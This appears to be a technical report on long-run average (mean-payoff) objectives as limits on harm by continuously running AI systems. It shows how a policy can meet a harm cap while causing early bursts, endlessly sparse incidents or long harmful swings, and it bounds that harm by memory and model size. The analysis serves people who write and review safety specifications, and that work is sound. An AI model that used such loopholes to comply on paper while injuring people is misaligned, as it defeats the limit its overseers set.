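# Long-run average objectives and early harm: prefix independence, window objectives and limits on AI behaviour

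## What a long-run average measures and why it ignores the start

A long-run average objective applies to a process with no planned end. It requires the average of some quantity over all the steps so far to settle on the correct side of a stated level as the number of steps grows without bound. Computer scientists who work on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, call this a mean-payoff objective and use it for properties such as the throughput of a network or the mean waiting time at a server. It could also serve as a limit on an AI system that runs around the clock, for example by allowing an average of no more than one harmful incident per hundred hours. But the long-run average of an endless process does not depend on what happens in any finite period at the start, so a system can do a great deal of damage early on and still comply.

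### Runs, policies and two kinds of environment

The theory models a system as a weighted graph with a finite number of states, arrows between them, and a number (the weight) on each arrow. Every state has at least one arrow out of it, so the process never gets stuck. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2024) describes a token that moves along one arrow per round, forever, and collects the weight of each arrow it crosses. The resulting infinite sequence of states and actions is called a run.

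A policy, called a strategy in the games literature, is the rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. Other policies need memory, such as one that takes a risky shortcut only if the last 99 steps were free of incidents, which requires a counter.

There are two standard ways to model what the policy does not control. In a two-player game, some states belong to an opponent, who chooses the arrow there, and a policy succeeds only if it meets the objective against every strategy the opponent could follow. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state is instead drawn at random from fixed, known probabilities. A network that loses one message in a hundred at random is an MDP, while a network on which an attacker chooses the messages to drop is a game. Doyen and colleagues treat both as special cases of a stochastic game,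 which has both an opponent and chance moves. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, turns an MDP into a game by deleting the probabilities and letting an adversary choose the next state wherever chance did. Anything a policy can ensure in that game holds on every possible run of the MDP, including runs that chance would almost never produce. For an AI system, an MDP roughly represents users who run into trouble by accident, and a game represents users who look for it.

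### Harm, cap and payoff

Let h be the harm at a step and c the cap, the average harm that the objective permits. The payoff at that step is w = c − h, which is positive when the step did less harm than the cap allows and negative when it did more. Defining the payoff this way follows the literature, where policies try to make payoffs large, and moves the threshold to zero. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) note in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* that using a zero threshold loses no generality, since rescaling and shifting the weights turns any fractional threshold into 0.

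The mean payoff of a run is the limit of its average payoff:

MP = lim (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n, as n → ∞.

The average payoff over the first n steps equals c minus the average harm over those steps, so the run meets the cap exactly when MP is at least 0.

The running example in this report is an AI system that takes one step an hour. Each step causes harm of 0 (a "clean" step) or 1 (an "incident"), and the cap is c = 0.01. A clean step then scores +0.01 and an incident scores −0.99. Multiplying by 100 gives the whole numbers +1 and −99, so 99 clean steps offset one incident.

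The limit in the formula may not exist, because a running average can swing back and forth forever. Authors therefore use either the lowest value it keeps returning to, as Brice (2026) does in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, or the highest, as Gaba does. The two values are equal for many runs. *Computer aided synthesis* (2017), a survey of games on graphs, considers runs that pass through an opening stretch and then repeat one cycle forever, for which both values equal the average weight of the cycle. If the cycle has 100 steps and one incident, the average harm is 0.01, whatever happened before the system entered it.

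### Why the opening stretch drops out

That last fact is an instance of prefix independence. Brice defines a payoff function μ as prefix-independent if μ(ρπ) = μ(π) for every finite history ρ and every run π that can follow it. For objectives that a run either meets or fails, Gaba splits prefix independence into two conditions. An objective is closed under prefixes if a run that meets it still does after any finite stretch is added to the front. It is closed under suffixes if a run that meets it still does after any finite stretch is removed from the front. A prefix-independent objective has both properties.

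The proof that the mean payoff has them takes a few lines. Let Aₘ be the average harm of a run over its first m steps. Put k further steps in front of the run, with total harm H. When the longer run reaches step n = k + m, its total harm is H + m·Aₘ, and its average harm is

(H + m·Aₘ) / n = Aₘ + (H − k·Aₘ) / n.

The last term is the entire effect of the added stretch. If no step can cause more than one unit of harm, then H and k·Aₘ both lie between 0 and k, so the term is at most k/n in size. Since k is fixed, the term tends to 0 as n grows. Two sequences whose difference tends to 0 have the same limit or, if neither has a limit, the same lim inf and lim sup. Adding a stretch therefore doesn't change either version of the mean payoff, and the same calculation in reverse shows that removing one doesn't either.

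In the simplest case, the system does no harm after the opening stretch. Then Aₘ = 0, and the early harm contributes only H/n to the average.

The proof assumes only that the opening is finite and that the harm of a single step has an upper limit. The second assumption always holds in a finite graph, because the graph has only finitely many weights. The proof works however large H is.

### A thousand incidents and full compliance

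Suppose a policy causes one incident in each of its first 1,000 steps and none afterwards. Its average harm up to any later step n is 1,000/n.

| Steps taken | Time at one step an hour | Average harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 days | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 11.4 years | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 0.001 |

The average first falls to the cap after 100,000 hours. Summing the payoffs gives the same result. The total is −990 after the burst and then rises by 0.01 an hour, so it takes 99,000 further hours to return to zero. The average is above the cap for more than eleven years, but the policy complies throughout because the limit of 1,000/n is 0.

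A tighter cap does not help, because the limit of 0 satisfies a cap of 0.001, one in a billion, or 0. Lowering c only delays when the running average falls to it.

A policy that causes one incident every 50 steps forever has an average harm of 0.02, which violates the cap. After 1,000 steps it has caused 20 incidents, while the policy with the initial burst has caused 1,000. The steady policy's total does not reach 1,000 until step 50,000, nearly six years in. Yet the burst policy satisfies the objective and the steady one does not. That ranking is right over an infinite horizon, because the steady policy's incidents grow without end and the other's stop at 1,000, but it is a poor guide for people affected during the first six years.

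Prefix independence also limits what a monitor can report. An auditor who finds 1,000 incidents in 1,000 hours has not found a breach of a long-run average limit, since the run may still go on to comply. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study a similar class of yes/no specifications, called absolute liveness specifications, which they describe as impossible for any finite prefix of an agent's behaviour to violate. They count this as an advantage for systems that run without a reset, because a mistake made while learning never puts the goal out of reach. When the specification is a limit on harm, the same property means that a running system's log can never prove a violation, as long as the system can still stop causing incidents.

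After an early burst of harm, the continuations that comply with the objective are exactly those that would have complied if the system had reached the same state without causing harm. The objective therefore gives the system no reason to be more careful afterwards.

### Objectives that do count the start

Other common objectives are sensitive to the start of a run. The simplest is "never enter this state", which verification researchers call a safety objective. Gaba classifies it as closed under suffixes but not under prefixes. Removing the beginning of a run that never enters the forbidden state leaves a run that still never enters it, but adding one forbidden step to the beginning of any run violates the objective. A violation also happens at a definite moment, which a monitor can record. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that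 many methods for training AI systems under constraints cap the expected cost of a policy, which is weaker than a limit that must hold at every step.

Total payoff, the limit of the sum of payoffs with no division by n, is closed under neither prefixes nor suffixes. Chatterjee and colleagues use this fact when they move thresholds to zero. For total payoff, they can shift the value of every run by adding one arrow with the right weight at the start, but for mean payoff they have to change every weight in the graph. In the running example, suppose a system settles into one incident every 100 steps. Each cycle of 100 payoffs sums to 0, so the running total is 0 at the end of each cycle and the run meets a requirement that its total payoff be at least 0. If the burst of 1,000 incidents comes first, the total stays near −990 forever and the run fails that requirement. Its mean payoff is 0 with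 or without the burst, so it still meets the cap.

Total payoff counts early harm but does not close the gap, because later good behaviour can offset that harm, however long it takes. If the system causes no incidents after the burst, its running total climbs by 0.01 an hour, passes zero after 11.4 years and keeps growing without limit. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) lists other conditions that depend on the prefix: reachability ("eventually get there"), energy (the running total must never fall below a floor) and discounted payoff, which gives later steps less weight.

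### Why verification uses the long run anyway

Many systems have no natural end point at which to total their results. de Alfaro (1998), in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, lists system throughput, average response time and mean time between failures among the quantities that only a long-run average captures. Kazemi and colleagues give autonomous monitoring and industrial process control as examples of tasks in which a learning system runs once, without interruption. They prefer averages to discounting for such tasks, partly because a discounted solution is sensitive to where the system starts.

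Ignoring the start is sensible for a server that will run for years, because time lost on its first morning hardly matters afterwards. Researchers in neighbouring fields have nonetheless described the drawback. In control theory, the 2024 paper *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* says the major issue with the average criterion is that it makes a system's transients (its behaviour before it settles down) irrelevant. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, make the same criticism in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The problem is most serious for harm, because an incident in the third hour injures people as much as one in the third year, and a decade of quiet operation does not undo the injuries.

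*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part way to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The MDP or game is part of the world model, while the harm function, the cap and the averaging rule are part of the specification. A perfect verifier would certify the policy with the 1,000 incidents because that policy meets the specification, and a better model or a stronger proof would not change that.

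The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy the specification will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.00001, that bound is 99 percent over 1,000 steps, 37 percent over the 100,000 steps that the running average needs to come down to the cap, and zero for an endless run. This is a worst case, since one wrong prediction need not break a cap on an average, but it is a reason to prefer specifications with a finite horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that society could set a required level of safety as the yearly frequency of harmful events of a given size, which again favours a finite horizon. A rate of 0.01 an hour comes to about 88 incidents a year, and the policy with the burst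 exceeds that number on its fourth day.

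## How much harm a long-run average permits

A long-run average objective does not by itself limit early harm. Any limit depends on how much memory the policy has and on whether an opponent or chance controls the environment.

The quantity to track is the running total of payoffs. Since each payoff is c − h, the first n steps satisfy

total harm = c·n − running total.

The term c·n is the harm that the cap allows over n steps, so a negative running total measures harm beyond that allowance. The initial burst was 1,000 incidents against an allowance of 10, so the total was −990. A reviewer can find the worst harm that an objective permits by finding the lowest running total that a compliant policy can reach.

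### Harm that never stops

Suppose a policy causes an incident at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By step n it has caused about √n incidents, so its average harm is about 1/√n, which tends to 0. But the number of incidents grows without limit, reaching 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. Even a cap of zero on long-run average harm allows this. With c = 0, each incident has a payoff of −1 and each clean step has a payoff of 0, so the total payoff falls without limit while the long-run mean payoff is 0, as required.

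Incidents at square-numbered steps are a mild case, because a policy meets a cap of zero on long-run average harm whenever its count of incidents grows more slowly than n, the number of steps. If each step is an hour, a policy that has caused about n^0.9 incidents by step n causes some 3,500 in its first year, or one in 40 percent of all hours. Its average harm does not fall to 0.01 until step 10²⁰, after 11 quadrillion years, but the policy still complies because the limit is 0.

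Harms can also become smaller instead of less frequent. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, mention the payoffs −1/2, −1/3, −1/4 and so on. These are all negative, but both the payoffs and their average tend to 0. Their sum falls without bound, though slowly, reaching only about −13 after a million steps. This pattern needs infinitely many sizes of harm, so it cannot occur in a finite graph.

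A learning system can cause endless sparse harm without any bad intent if it keeps trying uncertain actions at longer and longer intervals. Wang and Si (2026) prove in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that an optimal long-run average can hide arbitrarily poor early performance.

### Sparse harm needs a clock

A policy that causes incidents on square-numbered steps needs a counter with no upper limit to track the current step, so a policy with finite memory cannot follow the pattern forever. There are only finitely many combinations of state and memory content, so one eventually recurs, and if neither chance nor an opponent interferes, the run repeats from there. An incident inside the repeating stretch makes the average harm positive, at least one divided by the length of the stretch. If average harm is capped at zero, such a policy must therefore stop causing harm after finitely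 many steps.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example with two states, s and u. The agent has to keep returning to s, where its payoff is 0, and its payoff is 1 for each step it spends in u. If each visit to s counts as an incident, the average payoff is 1 minus the average harm. An agent with unlimited memory can stay in u for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. After ten such stays it has visited s ten times in 2,056 steps, and its average harm tends to 0. An agent with m memory values repeats its run with a period of at most 2m steps, so its average harm is at least 1/(2m). To meet the cap of 0.01 in this game, an agent therefore needs at least 50 memory values.

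The finite memory of real systems is not much protection. A 64-bit clock can count far more hours than any system will run, so a policy that reads the date can follow the square-number pattern throughout its use.

### A floor for memoryless policies

By contrast, if a memoryless policy secures an average payoff of at least 0 against every opponent in a finite two-player game, its running total of payoffs has a lower bound.

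First, the payoffs on every cycle that the run can reach sum to at least 0. Once the policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices left. If the opponent could reach a cycle with a negative sum, it could repeat that cycle forever and make the average payoff negative, which contradicts the policy's guarantee of an average of at least 0.

The second step takes the run apart. Write down the states in the order in which the run visits them. Whenever a state appears that is already on the list, the steps since its earlier appearance form a cycle, and deleting them removes a sum of at least 0. What remains at the end contains no state twice, so it has at most |S| states and |S| − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states in the game. No step pays less than −W, where W is the largest absolute payoff. Hence, at every moment,

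running total ≥ −(|S| − 1)·W.

Chatterjee and colleagues delete cycles in the same way for a related result on windows. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) gives the same number in another form. In games where a balance must never go negative, a starting credit of (|S| − 1)·W is enough in any state from which the player can win at all.

The bound is tight. Suppose 1,000 states form a line, each transition out of them causes an incident, and the line ends in a state where no further incidents occur. The graph has 1,001 states and W is 0.99, so the floor is −990, and the 1,000 incidents bring the running total to exactly −990. In a model with 50 states, a memoryless policy that meets the cap can never exceed its allowance by more than 49 × 0.99, or about 48.5 incidents. Its first-year allowance is 87.6, so it causes at most 136 incidents that year.

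The same argument works from any later step, because it uses only cycles that the run can still reach, so no stretch of the run can lose more than (|S| − 1)·W. A long clean record therefore doesn't increase the harm a memoryless policy can do. It does for a policy that keeps a running total. After ten clean years that total is +876, and the policy can then cause 884 incidents in a row without the total going below zero. Mayr, Schewe and colleagues (2017), in *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives*, call a limit on the loss over every stretch a storage condition, and a memoryless policy that guarantees the cap in a game always meets such a condition.

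### What memory and scale add

A policy with m memory values behaves like a memoryless policy on a larger graph, whose points are pairs of a state and a memory value. The floor becomes −(m·|S| − 1)·W, and Najib derives nearly the same figure, −m·|S|·W. Each extra bit of memory doubles m and so roughly doubles the harm that the objective allows. In a model with one state and two actions, one clean and one harmful, a policy with 20 bits of memory can choose the harmful action 1,048,575 times in a row, which takes about 120 years at one action per hour, and then behave well forever. An AI agent that saves notes to files has far more than 20 bits of memory, so its floor is correct but too low to be useful.

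A reviewer who has the policy and the model can get a more precise answer than the formula gives. Najib checks a memoryless policy with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths when some arrows have negative weights. If the algorithm finds a negative cycle that the run can reach, the policy violates the cap. If it finds none, it returns the lowest running total with which a run can arrive at each state, and the smallest of these (or 0, if none is negative) is the exact worst case. Computing time grows with the number of states times the number of arrows, which is practical for models of moderate size.

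The floor also scales with W, which the cap does not limit. Suppose the harm scale runs up to 10,000, for an accident as bad as 10,000 ordinary incidents. With only two states, a policy can cause such an accident on its first step and no harm afterwards, and still comply with any cap, including zero. The accident can also recur. One every million steps, or every 114 years, gives an average harm of exactly 0.01. To exclude accidents of this size, an objective has to forbid them directly, for example with a safety objective on the steps that could cause them.

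### When a bounded total comes free

Chatterjee and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 of their paper that, in a finite game with one kind of payoff, some policy secures a mean payoff of at least 0 if and only if some policy secures a total payoff of at least some finite number.

One direction is simple. If the running total never falls below some finite number, its average over n steps is at least that number divided by n, which tends to 0. The other direction relies on a theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, who showed that a player who can secure a given average in a finite game can do so with a memoryless policy. The floor derived above then applies to that policy. (The proof in the paper counts the path into a cycle separately from the cycle in progress and arrives at −2(|S| − 1)·W, twice as low as necessary.)

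The lemma compares policies and doesn't hold for every individual run. For example, a run with incidents at square-numbered steps has an average harm of 0 but an unlimited total. In a finite game with a single cap, a reviewer doesn't have to accept such a run. If any policy can meet the cap, a memoryless policy can meet it with a bounded excess, and the only drawback is a restriction on how the policy works.

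That stops being true when there are several caps. Chatterjee and colleagues give a counterexample with two cycles and three payoffs, which can be restated in terms of harm. A system has two modes. The first scores +1 on one group's measure and −1 on another's, and the second does the reverse. Every change of mode causes an incident on a third measure, whose cap is zero. One group's total falls forever if the system stops changing modes, and the third total falls forever if it doesn't stop, so no policy keeps all three totals above a fixed floor.

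The three averages can still reach 0 if the system spends one step in each mode, then two in each, then three, and so on. After R rounds it has taken about R² steps and changed modes about 2R times, and neither group's total has dropped by more than about R. Divided by R², both the number of mode changes and the drops tend to 0. The mode changes cause about 2√n incidents in n steps, so the square-number pattern reappears, this time because the caps force it.

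A finite-memory policy can come close. If it changes modes every 1,000 steps, the third measure averages one incident per 1,000 steps, and if the cap is 0.001 instead of zero, the excess stays bounded. Najib cites a general result that if some policy secures averages of at least 0 on several measures at once, then for any α above 0 a finite-memory policy secures at least −α on each. It is therefore reasonable to loosen several caps slightly and require finite memory, though the memory may have to grow as α shrinks. Checking limits on totals is much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that with five payoffs no algorithm can decide, for every game, whether a policy can secure given total payoffs on all of them.

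### Chance removes the certain floor

In finite MDPs, memoryless policies are again as good as any others for the long-run average, as Mayr and Munday recall. (In MDPs with infinitely many states, a good policy may need both a step counter and a tally of payoffs.) However, a long-run average of at least 0 no longer guarantees a floor on the running total. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, show that the two requirements are equivalent in games but not in MDPs.

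A simple random walk shows the difference. Each step pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The average payoff is 0.2 with probability 1, comfortably above 0. Let q be the probability that the running total ever falls one below its starting point. Either the first step is a loss, which has probability 0.4, or it is a gain, and the total must then drop by one twice, which has probability q². So

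q = 0.4 + 0.6·q²,

and the solutions are 2/3 and 1. The walk drifts upwards and has some chance of never going below its start, which rules out 1. To fall 10 below the start, the total has to drop by one ten times over, so the probability of ever doing so is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent. For 20 below it is about 0.03 percent. The probability is never zero at any depth, so no floor holds for certain.

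Chatterjee and Doyen explain why this is general. A run that breaks a floor does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of chance moves that the model allows has positive probability. A floor therefore holds with probability 1 only if it would also hold against an opponent who chose the chance outcomes. If every step carries some risk of an incident, however small, such an opponent could cause an incident at every step. No policy can then guarantee the floor, so a specification has to state an acceptable probability of breaking it instead.

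A policy that meets the cap exactly is in a worse position. Mayr and colleagues compare a state where the total drifts upwards with one where it rises or falls with equal probability. With the upward drift, a starting credit of k lasts forever with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. With equal odds, any starting credit runs out with probability 1. In the running example, a system that causes an incident each hour with probability exactly 0.01 satisfies the cap, but its excess over the allowance will eventually exceed any given number of incidents. This happens slowly, because the standard deviation of the number of incidents is only about 9 after one year and 93 after a century, when the allowance is 8,766.

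Staying below the cap makes large excesses rare, and a standard bound from insurance mathematics limits how likely they are. The bound uses the number θ above 0 for which the expected value of e^(−θw) over one step equals 1. The expected value of e^(−θ × running total) then stays at 1 forever, and a quantity of this kind has probability at most e^(−θK) of ever reaching e^(θK). The probability that the running total ever falls K below its start is therefore at most e^(−θK). For the random walk, e^(−θ) is 2/3, which gives the same answer as before. For a system that causes incidents with probability 0.005 an hour, half the cap, θ is about 1.27, so the chance that it ever exceeds its allowance by 10 incidents is at most about 3 in a million.

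The calculation assumes that outcomes in different hours are independent. Incidents with a common cause, such as a faulty software update, come in clusters, and the real probability is then higher, possibly much higher.

### Zero average harm under chance

A cap of zero gives a stronger result when the policy has finite memory. Fixing such a policy in a finite MDP leaves a finite Markov chain, a process in which chance alone determines each transition. The run eventually leaves some states for good and ends up in a group of others, each of which it revisits forever with a positive long-run frequency. A harmful state in such a group would add its harm times its frequency to the average. So if the average harm is 0, the run eventually stops visiting harmful states.

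Expected total harm is then finite, because from each of those states there is a positive chance of leaving for good within |S| steps. A reviewer can compute it by solving one linear equation per state, in which the expected harm from a state equals the harm there plus the probability-weighted expected harm from its successors. The total can still be very large. Suppose a system in a faulty mode causes one incident an hour and recovers only after passing 20 hourly checks in a row. Each check has a 50 percent chance of success, and a failure resets the count. The expected time to recovery is 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 hours, or 239 years, and about one run in twenty takes more than 700 years. Yet the model has only 21 states, and its long-run average harm is 0 with probability 1. In a 21-state game with a cap of zero, a memoryless policy that meets the cap could cause at most 20 incidents. That bound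 doesn't apply to the faulty system, because an opponent who controlled the check results could make one check in every 20 fail, and the policy would then break the cap.

Every run of the faulty system has a finite number of incidents, but no single limit holds for every run. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a similar finite MDP, where a policy's running total almost surely stays above some lower bound, but no single bound works for all runs. A reviewer of such a system should ask for the expected harm and a high percentile of harm, because the harm has no maximum across runs.

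The table gives the lowest running total for a policy that meets a single cap.

| Policy and environment | Worst running total | What fixes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory, any environment | No floor, even with a cap of zero | Nothing, as long as the excess grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Memoryless, against an opponent | −(states − 1)·W | Number of states and worst single step |
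| m memory values, against an opponent | −(m × states − 1)·W | The same, with each bit of memory doubling m |
| Finite memory, chance, average harm below the cap | No certain floor, but deep falls are very unlikely | Margin below the cap, and harm in states left for good |
| Finite memory, chance, average harm equal to the cap, independent incidents | Passes every floor with probability 1 | Nothing, though typical depth grows like √n |
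| Finite memory, chance, cap of zero | Finite on every run, with no common floor | Time spent in harmful states before leaving them for good |

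## Choosing the limit: lower or upper, expected or almost sure

The floors in the previous section apply to policies that comply with a cap, and whether a policy complies can depend on how the objective defines the limit. A running average may never settle on one value, so the objective has to use a limit that always exists. If chance affects the system, the objective must also specify whether the cap applies to each run or only to the expected value over all runs.

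### Which limit is the strict one

The average payoff equals c minus the average harm, so it is lowest when the average harm is highest. The strict requirement is therefore that the lower limit of the average payoff be at least 0, or equivalently that the upper limit of the average harm be at most c. This means that, for any level above the cap c, the running average harm eventually stays below that level.

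The lenient requirement uses the upper limit of the payoff, or equivalently the lower limit of the harm. The average harm then only has to keep returning to the cap, or arbitrarily close to it, and may rise to any level between returns.

A specification that uses "lim inf" without stating whether it averages payoff or harm could be strict or lenient. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) maximise the lower limit for rewards and minimise the upper limit for costs, and they note that the two problems mirror each other. Copying "lim inf" from a paper about rewards into a cap on harm turns a strict requirement into a lenient one.

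### Blocks that double in length

Suppose a clean step has a payoff of +1 and a harmful step has a payoff of −1, which corresponds to a cap of c = 0.5 with all payoffs doubled. A policy that alternates clean and harmful blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on passes one test and fails the other.

| Block just finished | Steps so far | Running total | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1 step | 1 | +1 | 1 |
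| Harmful, 2 steps | 3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Clean, 4 steps | 7 | +3 | 0.43 |
| Harmful, 8 steps | 15 | −5 | −1/3 |
| Clean, 16 steps | 31 | +11 | 0.35 |
| Harmful, 32 steps | 63 | −21 | −1/3 |

The average is exactly −1/3 at the end of every harmful block and approaches 1/3 at the ends of the clean blocks. Its upper limit is 1/3 and its lower limit is −1/3, so the policy passes with lim sup and fails with lim inf. The running average of harm keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

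If each block is r times as long as the one before, the average payoff swings between −(r − 1)/(r + 1) and +(r − 1)/(r + 1), or about ±0.82 for r = 10. If r keeps growing, the swing approaches the full range from −1 to +1. The swing persists only if the blocks grow in proportion to the time already elapsed. With block lengths 1, 2, 3, …, the running total after n blocks is at most about n/2 while the number of steps is about n²/2, so the average tends to 0 and the lower and upper limits agree.

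Under the report's usual cap of 0.01, a policy that starts with a harmful block and uses r = 99 exactly meets the lenient test. It causes an incident in its first hour, none in the next 99 hours, one in each of the next 9,801 hours (more than a year), and then none for 111 years. At that point its average harm is back to 0.01. The next harmful block lasts nearly 11,000 years and raises the average to 0.99.

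Swings of this kind, like incidents at square-numbered steps, require a clock or a count that grows without limit. Brázdil and colleagues point out that when outcomes are random, almost every run of a finite-memory policy has a well-defined average.

### One cap: the strict reading costs nothing

Chatterjee and colleagues show that in a finite game with a single payoff, the choice of limit does not affect who wins. If some policy guarantees an upper limit of at least 0 against every opponent, so does some memoryless policy. As in the derivation of the floor, every cycle the opponent can force against this memoryless policy then has a sum of at least 0, so the policy also guarantees a lower limit of at least 0.

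The same holds when chance replaces the opponent. Mayr and Munday recall that in finite MDPs a memoryless policy that is optimal for the lower limit is also optimal for the upper one. Wang and Si state that when the model is known, the best value is the same for both limits, although the two values can differ for a policy that uses its history.

These results are about whether a compliant policy exists. The choice of limit does matter when a reviewer has a particular policy to judge, which is the usual case. In a model with one state, one clean action and one harmful action, the policy with doubling blocks is available and passes the lenient test. With a single cap, the author can choose the strict reading, which excludes such policies without making the objective any harder to meet.

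In models with infinitely many states, the lower and upper averages can differ even when there are no choices to make. Mayr and Munday give a chain of states without choices in which the payoff at step n is (−1)ⁿ·2ⁿ, so the lower average is minus infinity and the upper average is plus infinity. Averages can't diverge like that when harm per step is between 0 and 1, but an infinite chain of states that follows the doubling blocks has the same ±1/3 swing without any policy.

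### Several caps: the two limits come apart

Suppose a system can protect only one of two groups of users at a time. An hour protecting group A has payoff (1, 0), an hour protecting group B has payoff (0, 1), and an hour switching between them has payoff (0, 0). This example comes from *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012), with the payoffs halved.

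At any moment the two running averages add up to at most 1, so their lower limits do too. The best equal result is therefore (1/2, 1/2). The system reaches it as the two-mode system in the previous section does, by giving both groups equally long stays in each round and lengthening the stays from round to round.

With upper limits, the system can reach (1, 1). It protects A until A's average is close to 1, then protects B until B's average is even closer, and keeps alternating with ever longer stays. Each average keeps returning to nearly 1. If an unprotected hour counts as one unit of harm, both groups meet a cap of zero under the lenient reading, although at least one of them is unprotected at every hour.

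The stays become very long. If the system switches whenever the current group's average reaches 0.99, the total elapsed time grows a hundredfold from one switch to the next. If it starts with one hour for A, it then leaves A unprotected until hour 100, B until hour 10,000, and A again until hour 1,000,000, a gap of 113 years.

A policy with finite memory can't achieve either result, because any repeating cycle that serves both groups includes some switching hours. But the loss is small, since a cycle of 99 hours for each group plus two switching hours gives each group an average of 0.495. A finite-memory policy that guarantees its averages under one limit also guarantees them under the other, so the choice of limit doesn't matter if finite memory is required. This is a second reason, besides the bounded excess described earlier, to loosen several caps slightly and require finite memory.

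### How hard each version is to check

A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, and most researchers believe that no coNP-complete problem has a fast general algorithm.

For a game with one payoff, the problem is in both classes, since the winning side's memoryless policy serves as the proof. Ohlmann (2026) wrote in March, in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, that despite decades of work nobody knew a deterministic algorithm that runs in less than exponential time. That may have changed, as the reference list of *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) includes an OpenAI preprint, dated 25 September 2026, whose title announces deterministic "quasipolynomial-time"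 mean-payoff games. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The claim is tentative until specialists have checked the proof.

With several payoffs, the lenient reading is easier to check. Velner and colleagues find, for each payoff separately, the states from which the opponent can defeat it, delete them, and repeat until no such states remain. From every remaining state, the policy can secure each payoff on its own. To secure them all, it plays for one payoff at a time until that payoff's average is within a small margin of 0, then moves to the next, and later halves the margin. With k payoffs and |S| states, the deletion procedure requires solving about k·|S| single-payoff games, so any faster algorithm for one payoff would also speed up this case.

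The strict reading has no such shortcut, because all the averages have to be good at the same time. Its decision problem is coNP-complete. The table lists these results, along with those of Brázdil and colleagues for the case with chance.

| Objective | Environment | Deciding whether a policy exists | Memory the policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payoff, either limit | Opponent | In NP and coNP | None |
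| Several payoffs, upper limits | Opponent | In NP and coNP | Infinite |
| Several payoffs, lower limits | Opponent | coNP-complete | Infinite |
| Several payoffs, finite-memory policies only | Opponent | coNP-complete | Finite |
| Several expected averages | Chance | Polynomial time | Two memory values and random choices |
| Several averages, each run, with a stated probability | Chance | Polynomial time | Infinite, or none within any small margin if the policy may randomise |

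In the games with infinite-memory policies, the opponent needs no memory, so a policy may have to keep an ever-growing record to do well against an opponent that reacts the same way each time it reaches a given state.

### Expected average or the average of each run

When the model includes chance, one policy can produce many runs, and a cap on average harm can apply to them in two ways. An expectation objective caps the mean of the runs' average harm, weighted by their probabilities. A satisfaction objective requires a run's average harm to be within the cap with at least a stated probability. If that probability is 1, the policy must meet the cap almost surely.

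Suppose a fair coin toss in the first hour decides a system's future. On heads, the system causes an incident every 50 hours forever, which is an average harm of 0.02. On tails, it never causes one. The expected average is 0.01, so the policy meets the cap in expectation, but half of its runs exceed the cap and no run has an average of 0.01.

Brázdil and colleagues use a file server to make the same point. A user has a 20 percent chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80 percent chance of a connection at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which no user gets. They suggest using the expectation to judge the combined behaviour of many instances of a system, and the satisfaction objective to judge particular runs.

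An operator of 1,000 copies can rely on the expected average if each copy tosses its own coin, but not if one toss decides for all of them. With separate tosses, about 500 copies turn out harmful and the fleet causes around 10 incidents an hour, which is what the cap is meant to allow. With a single toss, for instance in the training run that produced all the copies, the fleet causes either 20 incidents an hour or none.

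An expected cap puts some limit on bad runs. Harm is never negative, so the probability that a run's average harm reaches k times the expected value is at most 1/k (Markov's inequality). With an expected cap of 0.01, at most one run in ten can average 0.1 or more, and at most one in a hundred can have an incident at every step. A policy that, with probability 1 percent, causes an incident at every step forever, and otherwise causes none, meets the cap exactly. To keep the probability of exceeding an average of 0.01 below 1 percent, a designer can cap the expected average just under 0.0001, though this may rule out many harmless policies.

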